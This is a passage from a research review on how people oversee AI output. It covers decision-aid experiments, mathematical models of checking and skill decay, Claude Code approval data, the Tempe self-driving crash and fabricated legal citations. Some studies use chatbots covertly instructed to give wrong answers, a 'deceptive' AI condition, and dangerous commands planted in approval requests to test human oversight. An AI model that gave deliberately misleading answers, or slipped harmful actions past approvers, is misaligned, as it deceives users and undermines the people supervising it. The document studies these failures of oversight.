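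*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) gives a harsher example. A person who is right 60% of the time alone gets an aid that is right 70% of the time, and she accepts half of its advice at random. When she rejects the advice, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, so she is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If she can partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, they are right 66% of the time. That is better than she does alone, but she would be right 70% of the time if she accepted all the advice.

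Lehner and colleagues conclude that considering the advice is counterproductive unless the user can identify when she or the aid is likely to be wrong. Their example depends on how much worse she does after rejecting the advice, and someone with plenty of time might lose nothing by considering it.

Even ideal use of a good aid leaves little for a weaker person to add. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate this with signal detection theory, for an aid that gives a yes-or-no answer and a person who has independent evidence of her own. If d′_H is the person's sensitivity and d′_A is the aid's, the best sensitivity they can reach together is approximately

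√(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

For a person with a sensitivity of 1 and an aid with a sensitivity of 2, the exact calculation gives a combined sensitivity of about 2.06. If half the cases are positive and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person alone is right 69% of the time and the aid alone 84%. Together they are right 85% of the time at best, when the person gives the aid exactly the right weight. If she trusts it too little, the team does worse than the aid alone. People and aids gain most from each other when they are about equally good.

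The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the best accuracy Dell'Acqua's recruiters could have achieved. Working alone, they were right 72% of the time, so by the formula their best possible accuracy was about 80% with the AI that was 75% accurate and 87% with the one that was 85% accurate. They reached about 75% and 74%. The better AI raised the best possible accuracy by about seven points, but the recruiters' actual accuracy did not improve.

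Many experiments have found that people trust good aids too little. Meyer and Kuchar review earlier studies in which people changed their decision criterion in response to a cue, but by less than they should have. But in one of these studies, people given a highly valid cue seemed to rely more on it and pay less attention to the sound they had to detect, even though the sound alone would still have been the better guide.

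*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the online psychology magazine *In-Mind*, lists studies of baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews in which people helped by an AI did worse than the AI alone. It suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, underestimate the AI's accuracy even after seeing the statistics, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. The wish to contribute could explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters, whom he had hired for their judgement, overruled an AI that was practically always right. Dell'Acqua did not test this explanation, and the recruiters may simply have doubted what he told them about the AI.

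### People who accept wrong answers

Experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) seem to contradict these findings. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, they found that people who consulted a chatbot usually adopted its answer even when it was wrong. They call this "cognitive surrender".

Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

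People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This means they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions that the chatbot would have answered wrongly. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, at 77 against 65 out of 100, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

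The acceptance rate of 80% overstates how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too, so some participants probably already had the chatbot's answer in mind. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the wrong advice's effect. Shaw and Nave also infer from the answers that participants did not think critically about the advice, but a participant who considered a wrong answer and found the explanation convincing would have given the same answer.

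In a second study, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered participants' accuracy but did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice. In a third, some participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and were also slightly more likely to accept correct ones. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated.

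These results are consistent with people overruling good aids. In the first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. Rejecting answers at these rates helps when the chatbot is wrong half the time, but it would do more harm than good once the chatbot was right more than about 74% of the time. For people given money and feedback, the limit would be about 84%. The same habits can therefore look like too much trust in a bad adviser and too little trust in a good one. These limits assume that everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. Some people did not, so the real limits would be lower.

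Shaw and Nave gave everyone a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. They varied whether each answer was right, but not how reliable the chatbot was. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% of the questions right, compared with 46% on their own. The experiments did not test whether people would consult a more reliable chatbot more or scrutinise it less, although they are often read as evidence of what happens when AI gets better.

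### Physicians and radiologists

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, volunteers and online workers, apart from the recruiters. Expertise might protect people against wrong advice, but there is some evidence that it doesn't protect them much.

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts contained both factual errors and harmful omissions. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians dealt inadequately with each error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is some evidence that omissions are not harder for human readers to spot, although it comes from only four drafts.

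Fox and colleagues asked AI models to compare clinical notes with a transcript of the consultation, and measured how often the models scored a flawed note below the correct version. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of an AI reviewer scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. An AI reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for a tired physician when the main risk is that the draft leaves something out.

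Biro and colleagues did not ask any physicians to write replies without AI, so the simulation cannot show whether the AI made their replies worse.

In-Mind describes two studies in which radiologists made opposite mistakes with computer advice. In a 2004 study of computer-aided mammography by Alberdi and colleagues, radiologists missed cancers because they accepted incorrect output from the computer. In a 2022 experiment on lung cancer by Li and colleagues, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI 80%, but radiologists working with the AI did worse than the AI alone because they failed to use its good advice. Neither study shows whether radiologists look less carefully as the AI improves.

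### Where better AI raised accuracy

In several of the same experiments, AI that was accurate enough improved people's decisions. Dell'Acqua's near-perfect AI raised the share of correct decisions by 12.5 points. Averaged over all three AIs, recruiters with advice were right about 6 points more often than recruiters without it. Starke and Baber's participants also did best with the perfect aid, and took half the time. In-Mind mainly argues that people undermine good AI, but it also says that people are generally more accurate with AI help than alone.

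In the recruiting experiment, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% produced no gain, and raising it from 85% to near-perfect produced a gain of ten points. This resembles the right-hand side of the U in the model, where improving the AI helps again. But the recruiters followed the near-perfect AI no more than 85% of the time, and they worked almost as long as people without AI. In the model, they would have accepted nearly all of its advice and spent almost no effort.

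A team of a person and an AI can do better than one of them working alone but not the other. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis will care whether the AI improves on the unaided doctor, but to decide whether the doctor's review is worth having, it needs to compare the team with the AI alone. Most of the gains above are over the unaided person.

### Effort, accuracy and escaped errors

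The experiments bear on different parts of the original claim that people check less as AI improves.

| Source | Less effort with better AI? | Less accurate team with better AI? | More escaped errors with better AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | Yes in time, between 75% and 85%; no in clicks | No clear change in correct decisions; slightly lower when weighted by confidence | Possibly, but the averages are not good enough to say |
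| Starke and Baber | Only when the aid was perfect | No; most accurate with the perfect aid | None possible with a perfect aid |
| Anthis and colleagues | Did not measure checking; people were keener to use the tool | Did not measure | Did not measure |
| Shaw and Nave | Did not vary the chatbot's reliability | Lower than unaided when the chatbot was wrong, higher when it was right | Many escaped, but there was no better chatbot to compare |
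| Biro and colleagues | Did not vary the AI's error rate | Had no comparison group | Two thirds of the errors escaped, at one error rate |

The entry for the recruiters is uncertain, but Dell'Acqua reports both how often they agreed with each imperfect AI and how often they were right. Each time a recruiter disagreed with the AI, she either corrected a wrong recommendation or overruled a correct one, so these two rates are enough to calculate how often each kind of mistake occurred. With the 85% AI, recruiters accepted a wrong recommendation in about 7% of all decisions and overruled a correct one in about 18%. With the 75% AI, the figures are about 1% and 23%. Taken literally, recruiters accepted more of the AI's errors when the AI was more accurate, but the total number of wrong decisions stayed about the same because they also overruled fewer correct recommendations.

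The 1% is hard to believe, however, because it would mean that the recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors, although they were right only 72% of the time on their own. If they had caught 72%, they would have accepted errors in 7% of all decisions, the same as with the better AI. Dell'Acqua's averages come from regressions and his accuracy figures for the AIs are approximate, so small inaccuracies in either could account for much of the difference. He does not report how often recruiters followed each AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which would settle the matter.

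The experiments also didn't test the error rates that matter most for people who review drafts from current systems. Dell'Acqua compared error rates of 25%, 15% and practically zero, and Starke and Baber compared 20%, 10% and zero. Neither used an AI that was wrong 5%, 2% or 1% of the time, when errors are rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them but still common enough to do harm. Both experiments were also short. The recruiters used their AI for about an hour, and people may treat an AI quite differently after months of use.

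## How checking and skill change with repeated use

Users see only the errors they catch, so they can come to trust an AI more even if it hasn't improved. Lijo's checking model can be extended to calculate how much their trust can grow this way.

### Learning from caught errors only

In the model, a user who believes that the AI's error rate is p checks each draft for κ × ln(p/q†) minutes and catches a share 1 − q†/p of the errors. If p is below the checking threshold q†, she doesn't check at all. Suppose she reviews a large batch of drafts, then takes the share in which she found an error as her new estimate of the error rate. Every error she missed counts as a success for the AI. If the true error rate is q, her new estimate is

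q × s = q × (1 − q†/p)

This is less than q even if her first estimate was correct. She therefore checks the next batch a little less, catches fewer errors and lowers her estimate again.

The table shows a user who knows at the start that her AI makes errors in 3% of drafts. As in Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and the threshold is 0.85%.

| Batch | Error rate she believes | Checking time per draft | Detection rate | Escaped-error rate |
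|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 2 | 2.15% | 4.6 min | 60% | 1.19% |
| 3 | 1.81% | 3.8 min | 53% | 1.41% |
| 4 | 1.59% | 3.1 min | 47% | 1.60% |
| 5 | 1.40% | 2.5 min | 39% | 1.82% |
| 6 | 1.18% | 1.6 min | 28% | 2.16% |
| 7 | 0.84% | none | 0% | 3.00% |

The AI is equally accurate in every batch. By the seventh, the user has stopped checking, and she never starts again because, without checking, she finds no errors that would prompt her to.

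Checking doesn't always collapse like this. It settles at a stable level if the user's estimate leads her to catch exactly the share of errors that confirms it, which means

p = q × (1 − q†/p)

Multiplying by p gives p² − q × p + q × q† = 0, and the solutions are

p = [q ± √(q² − 4 × q × q†)] / 2

If q is less than 4q†, the number under the square root is negative and there is no solution. So checking can settle only if the AI's error rate is at least four times the checking threshold, which comes to 3.4% in this example. Above that rate, a user who starts with the right estimate ends up at the larger solution.

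| AI error rate (q) | Error rate she ends up believing | Escaped-error rate | Escaped-error rate if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the user stops checking, and the share of drafts that go out with an error nearly triples. Counting both checking time and escaped errors, she loses about 18 minutes per draft instead of 14.5. The AI's error rate has to fall to 1.1% before her unread drafts are as good as the ones she used to check. In the basic model, a better AI could let more errors through only if over-trust grew as the AI improved. Over-trust does grow for a user who learns in this way. She underestimates the error rate by a factor of 1.1 when it is 10%, 1.3 when it is 5%, and 2 when it is 3.4%.

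The smaller solution of the equation is a tipping point. If the AI's error rate is 5%, the tipping point is 1.1%. A user whose estimate starts below that will stop checking, even though a stable level exists. For example, someone who starts out believing that the AI is wrong 1% of the time catches 15% of its errors. She therefore finds errors in 0.75% of her drafts, which is below the tipping point, and stops checking.

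Chance can also push a user over the tipping point. If she judges the AI by her last 50 drafts, and it has the 5% error rate, she will find no errors in about one batch in seven. A user who judges the AI by her whole history with it is less affected by chance. But if the error rate is below 3.4%, she still passes the tipping point, only more slowly.

The weakest assumption is that the user forgets how imperfect her checking is. If she knows that six minutes of checking finds about 72% of errors, she can divide the 2.15% she found by 0.72 and recover the true 3%. If she always did this, her estimate would stay accurate for as long as she checked anything. People may make this correction roughly or not at all, and the calculation doesn't show which. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which, for a similar reason, people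 who supervise an AI may never learn whether it is better than they are.

### When missed errors come back

The calculation also assumes that missed errors never come back to the user. If a share r of them does, her estimate becomes q × [1 − (1 − r) × q†/p]. When half of them come back, the lowest error rate at which checking can settle halves, to 1.7%. The user of the AI with a 3% error rate then misses errors in about 1% of drafts instead of 3%. Even if she had stopped checking, she would start again, because errors would come back to her from 1.5% of her drafts.

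How many errors users hear about depends on the work. A program that crashes goes back to the programmer within minutes. A wrong figure in a report may surface a year later, when nobody remembers who approved it, and the reader who finds it may not tell anyone. To learn from an error, the user must also realise that the AI caused it and that her own check missed it.

People can change their habits after they discover a failure. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study, describes a science PhD student who had relied heavily on ChatGPT for statistical programming, "forgot how to do it" and noticed only when something went wrong. Over about two years the student cut back, and now uses the model mainly as a starting point for literature searches and for tasks that don't have to be completely accurate. The student's laboratory had also restricted AI use, so the failure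 was not the only reason to cut back. The account is consistent with experiments in which people who had seen an aid fail kept checking it, but it is one person's recollection.

### Supervising a coding agent

Programmers have more reason than most people to notice errors, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how their supervision of AI changes with experience. It analysed how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking.

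People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic thinks people can supervise effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

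The data fit that reading, but they also fit people checking less. A user who approves every action can correct the agent when it asks for approval, without interrupting it. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt it to correct it. Interruptions would therefore rise even if she were watching less closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of work steps.

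Most interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic's researchers used Claude to sort the reasons, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns, and some of those interruptions only add information.

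Anthropic lists other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more intervention. Because the agent asks for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The comparison may also mix different kinds of users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more inclined to use automatic approval from the start.

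Checking less could also be reasonable if the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. To tell whether the staff were checking too little, Anthropic would have to know how many errors they missed, and neither automatic approvals nor interruptions measure that.

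A second Anthropic study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), did measure missed errors, though only within single sessions. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests.

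The decline may have happened because the testers got tired, or because dozens of harmless requests taught them to expect the next one to be harmless too. Anthropic does not report choosing the moment of the swap at random, so testers who had already seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and even the early refusal rate was low. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly.

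In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so little can be concluded from that rate alone. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. They seem willing to disagree when a decision comes up occasionally and concerns what they want. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not to the user's liking, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better at finding errors in plans than in individual requests.

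### Studies that follow people over time

Few studies follow the same people for weeks or months, and most of those record trust or frequency of use instead of checking.

The closest evidence on checking comes from people who discussed possible misinformation with a chatbot over a month (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025)). Their agreement with the chatbot rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Their questioning of it rose from 12.8% at the start to 17.7% in week two, then fell to 15.6% in week four. That was still above the starting level, although a caption in the paper calls the change a decline. A measure of independent thinking stayed at around 7% throughout.

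Agreeing more often may have been reasonable, since the chatbot was usually helpful. MIT Media Lab, apparently describing the same study, reports that accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot's help. A well-calibrated user might well agree with it more often as she learned this. The study is therefore clearer evidence that people came to accept the chatbot's answers more often than that they checked them less.

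In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos and could either watch the relevant part or ask an AI. The study directly recorded whether they watched, but over three rounds rather than weeks. Between the first and third rounds, the number who watched the relevant part without asking the AI fell by 10% for short videos and 6% for long ones. The number who asked the AI without watching rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones.

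People checked a less accurate AI more, as the checking model predicts. With short videos, 7.9% of those with a helpful AI asked it a question and then checked the answer against the video, compared with 15.7% of those with a deceptive one. With long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Even with the deceptive AI, most people did not ask and then check.

Longer-term surveys find that people rely on AI more over time, but they can't show whether people catch fewer errors. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year, and their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87. Their positive and negative attitudes towards AI both weakened over the same period, so they did not become more dependent because they liked it more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people at one academic institute three times over about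 six months. AI use rose most for difficult problems, reaching 74%, and the paper concluded that checking was replacing producing the work as the main bottleneck. If so, people feel the burden of checking more, but this doesn't show whether they keep up with it.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, also found that people in every condition rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. As in the life-support simulation, these ratings don't measure how much people check.

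*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared a chatbot that gave only instructions, one that gave only answers and one that gave both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarizes research of this kind, in which formats that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

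If reliance built up earlier causes people to miss obvious errors later, the danger is greatest just after an AI has worked well for a long time and then changes, for instance because the user gives it a new kind of task. In the checking model, she would keep her old estimate of the error rate and so check too little. Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or detection rates, so it does not establish how large the effect is. It also does not show whether people stopped looking for errors or looked but no longer recognised them. Telling people that the AI has changed would help only those who had stopped looking.

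Researchers could settle most of this by planting the same errors in people's drafts in the first and sixth months of ordinary use and comparing how many people caught each time.

### How much practice keeps a skill

People who use AI for a long time may become worse at the work itself, as well as checking less. Singh and colleagues model this as a firm's choice of how much work to route through an employee and how much to leave to the AI. The employee's skill, s, is the share of tasks she would complete correctly on her own (elsewhere, s is the detection rate). The AI completes a larger share, α, when it works, but with probability π it fails and she has to do the task alone.

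The share of the work routed through her is h. Singh and colleagues call this engagement, and it includes careful review as well as doing tasks by hand. When the AI works and she is not involved, she loses skill through disuse. Over one period, the loss is

γ × (1 − h) × (1 − π) × (α − s)

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes. When she is involved, she learns, partly from seeing the AI's work and partly from having to manage without it. The gain is

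φ × h × π × (1 − π) × (α − s)

where φ is the rate of learning. The product π × (1 − π) is largest when the AI fails half the time and shrinks towards zero as failures disappear. Her skill stays constant when the loss equals the gain. The factors (1 − π) and (α − s) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving γ × (1 − h) = φ × h × π, so

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As the AI fails less often, π falls and the required share h rises. If skill erodes and builds at the same rate, she has to be involved in 77% of the work when the AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10%, and 99% when it fails 1%. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) uses the same formula with rates chosen for particular occupations. He gets 75% for software development, assuming the AI fails in 30% of cases, and 92% for radiology, assuming it fails in 10%.

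No experiment supplied the values of γ and φ behind these figures, and the formula assumes that people learn mainly when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues also consider other assumptions. If people learn from seeing good output and nothing from failures, the required share is the same however reliable the AI is. If engaged workers learn something from every case and a little more from failures, the share still rises as the AI improves, but it levels off. For example, with equal rates and a modest amount of learning from every case (0.25 on the model's scale), it levels off at 80% instead of climbing towards 100%.

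How much skill people lose depends on whether the way they work gives them practice even when the AI is right. If a radiologist writes down her own reading before she sees the AI's, she gets practice from every scan. If she reads the AI's answer first and usually agrees with it, she may get practice only when the AI is wrong and she notices.

Whether the employee notices a failure matters here because the failures in the model are visible. The AI is unavailable or can't handle the case, and the employee has to take over. In review work, many failures are drafts that look finished but contain an error, and an employee who approves one gets no practice from it. If she has also stopped checking because she learned only from the errors she caught, she learns nothing from the AI's remaining errors.

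#### Whether a firm should keep the skill

The firm needs the employee's skill only when the AI fails. If the share of tasks she does correctly falls from 60% to 40%, the firm's output falls by two percentage points when the AI fails in 10% of cases, but by only 0.2 points when it fails in 1%. Keeping up her skill is also expensive, because the AI does the routine work better than she does. In the model, a single firm therefore involves its employees less as it expects the AI to become more reliable, even though they then need more involvement to keep their skills. It mostly involves its least skilled workers, because they gain the most skill per hour.

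Competition for staff can change this. If wages are standardised across firms, workers may prefer employers whose jobs build more valuable skills. Firms then have a reason to involve people even if the AI doesn't fail, and that reason is strongest for highly skilled workers. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, and if what a job teaches has little effect on where they choose to work, competing firms in the model invest less in skill than a single firm would.

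Letting a skill go can therefore be the right decision, much as it can be right to stop checking below the threshold. But the model leaves out a large drawback of losing skill, because it counts skill only when the AI visibly fails. Reviewers also need skill to spot errors when the AI seems to be working, since "a check requires the knowledge to make it" (*Verification Learning Theory*, 2026).

The checking model can represent lost skill as a longer search time. If a reviewer's fading knowledge doubles that time to 10 minutes while the AI and the stakes stay the same, the checking threshold doubles to about 1.7%, and the lowest AI error rate at which her checking can settle at a steady level doubles to about 6.8%. The AI's 5% error rate is now below that minimum, so her checking dwindles to nothing, and the share of drafts that get past her with an error rises from about 1.1% to 5%.

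An automatic checker can hide the loss of human skill until the day it breaks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this with the signal detection theory that psychologists use for rare targets. The evidence about a possible error comes from three sources, which add up: a baseline I₀, the human's contribution NK (her capability, K, times the number of inspection steps, N) and the automatic checker's contribution G. If the checkers flag a fixed share of correct outputs, their miss rate is

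Φ(a − b₀ × √(I₀ + NK + G))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, a depends on the allowed share of false alarms, and b₀ is the size of the error.

Two hypothetical organisations each allow 5% false alarms, with I₀ and b₀ both equal to 1. In the first, people contribute 4 and the automatic checker contributes 4. In the second, people have lost their skill and contribute nothing, while a stronger checker contributes 8. Both miss about 9% of errors when the checker is working, so their records would look the same. If the checker stops working, the first misses 28% of errors and the second 74%. To keep the miss rate below 10% without the checker, people would have to contribute about 7.6, nearly twice what they contribute in the first organisation.

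### Evidence that skills fade

The most cited evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors got used to working with it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Singh and colleagues report. Bauer adds that each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures, so they were not beginners.

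A fall of six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate. If it reflects lost skill, the loss is serious, because a missed adenoma stays in the patient. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after could have differed in ways that changed the detection rate, however well the doctors looked. Bauer notes that other researchers have contested the causal interpretation and that the paper has a corrigendum. He treats its result as one data point among several.

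Singh and colleagues' model assumes that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill. If the doctors in the colonoscopy study were at that level and still got worse, the model is too optimistic about experts. If the AI found clearly more adenomas than they did, the decline is what the model predicts.

Airline pilots have let automation do much of the flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft and their reading of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed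 instrument.

The researchers did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. The pattern is still worrying for people who review AI output, because their work is almost entirely thinking. Fluent reading and editing might be a reviewer's equivalent of the pilots' intact control skills, and could easily remain while her ability to notice that an argument has gone wrong fades.

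The experimental evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, but it concerns failing to acquire skills rather than losing ones they had. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems but, once they lost access, scored below classmates who had never had it. Singh and colleagues also report that Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who relied on AI while learning a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code afterwards.

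In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software requirements for "smells", or signs that a requirement is badly written. With ChatGPT's help, they took about as long as without it but were less accurate. People generally did better in their second inspection, but those who had used ChatGPT in the first improved less. The task is close to the reviewer's because it also involves finding faults in a document. However, the participants were novices, and two sessions are too few to show whether the gap would last.

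A few minutes of AI help can affect how people work afterward. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved twelve problems with or without AI, then continued without it. While they had AI, participants solved more problems than the control group and gave up less often, but afterward they solved fewer and gave up more often. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but they note that weaker participants with AI could have passed by submitting its answers. The AI group may therefore have included more people who were already worse at fractions. If the effect is real, participants probably lost patience with working unaided, since a few minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions. Reviewers who lose patience in the same way may stop checking long before their skills fade.

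## What an uncaught error costs

A reviewer who has lost patience or skill lets more errors through, but the harm depends on which errors they are. Over any period, the total loss is the number of outputs, times the rate of uncaught errors per output, times the average loss from an uncaught error, which Lijo's checking model calls c. The experiments on checking can estimate the rate of uncaught errors but not c, because their planted errors harmed nobody.

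If the number of uncaught errors falls tenfold, their average cost, c, would have to rise tenfold for the total harm to stay the same. People sometimes argue that c does rise as errors become rarer, so a better AI may do as much harm as a worse one. Most of what we know about the cost of single errors comes from investigations of errors that ended badly. These cases overstate the typical cost because investigators rarely look into harmless errors, but they do record what the person checking was supposed to do and what she did.

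### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing an experimental driving system in the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

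The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over, and not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash.

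The operator's job was to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

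The crash killed the woman and stopped Uber's road tests everywhere for nine months. Uber closed its Tempe operation, where 254 operators had worked, and restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited laboratory research, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Some of the record fits this explanation. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. About nineteen minutes before the crash, the car warned her that its driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could still respond to a failure when there was a warning, but there was none before the fatal one.

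However, the show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have planned to watch it rather than let her attention drift. She may have learned on earlier runs that the car didn't need watching, or that her employer wasn't checking on her. Uber banned phone use, but supervisors seldom reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. Even so, they found 18 operators breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Blaming the car's reliability would require knowing whether she watched the road more closely on her early runs, which the NTSB's account doesn't make clear.

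### Invented cases in a trademark dispute

Lawyers have had a clear duty to check AI output since at least 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the first cases about AI-invented citations, the court did not object to reliable AI tools, but held that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company that a toy maker had sued over its trademark. In June 2025 he filed a brief that cited 60 cases, of which 14 did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). By his own account, he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself.

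Two days after Feldman filed, another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the errors. As Judge Failla describes in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Feldman blamed them on losing his subscription to a legal database. His response to the court attributed a quotation to a real decision that did not contain it, and his next brief cited another case that did not exist. To defend that citation, he submitted a screenshot of an online search whose first result was the case he should have cited.

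Failla entered a default judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct. In October 2026 she also awarded the lawyer who had reported the errors $38,877.59 in fees and costs. If looking up a case takes three minutes, checking all 60 would have taken three hours.

Reliability cannot explain this failure, because nearly a quarter of the cited cases were invented and Feldman kept filing unchecked citations after learning that his tools produced false ones. He told the other lawyer that he had assumed the references matched cases in his own files, which is a kind of trust, but not one based on a good record.

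Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 1,492 in the United States, including 885 in which people represented themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. The database had listed 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It therefore grew by about 450 decisions a quarter in 2026, somewhat faster than the plateau of 350 to 400 that Charlotin had described, though the additions may include older decisions.

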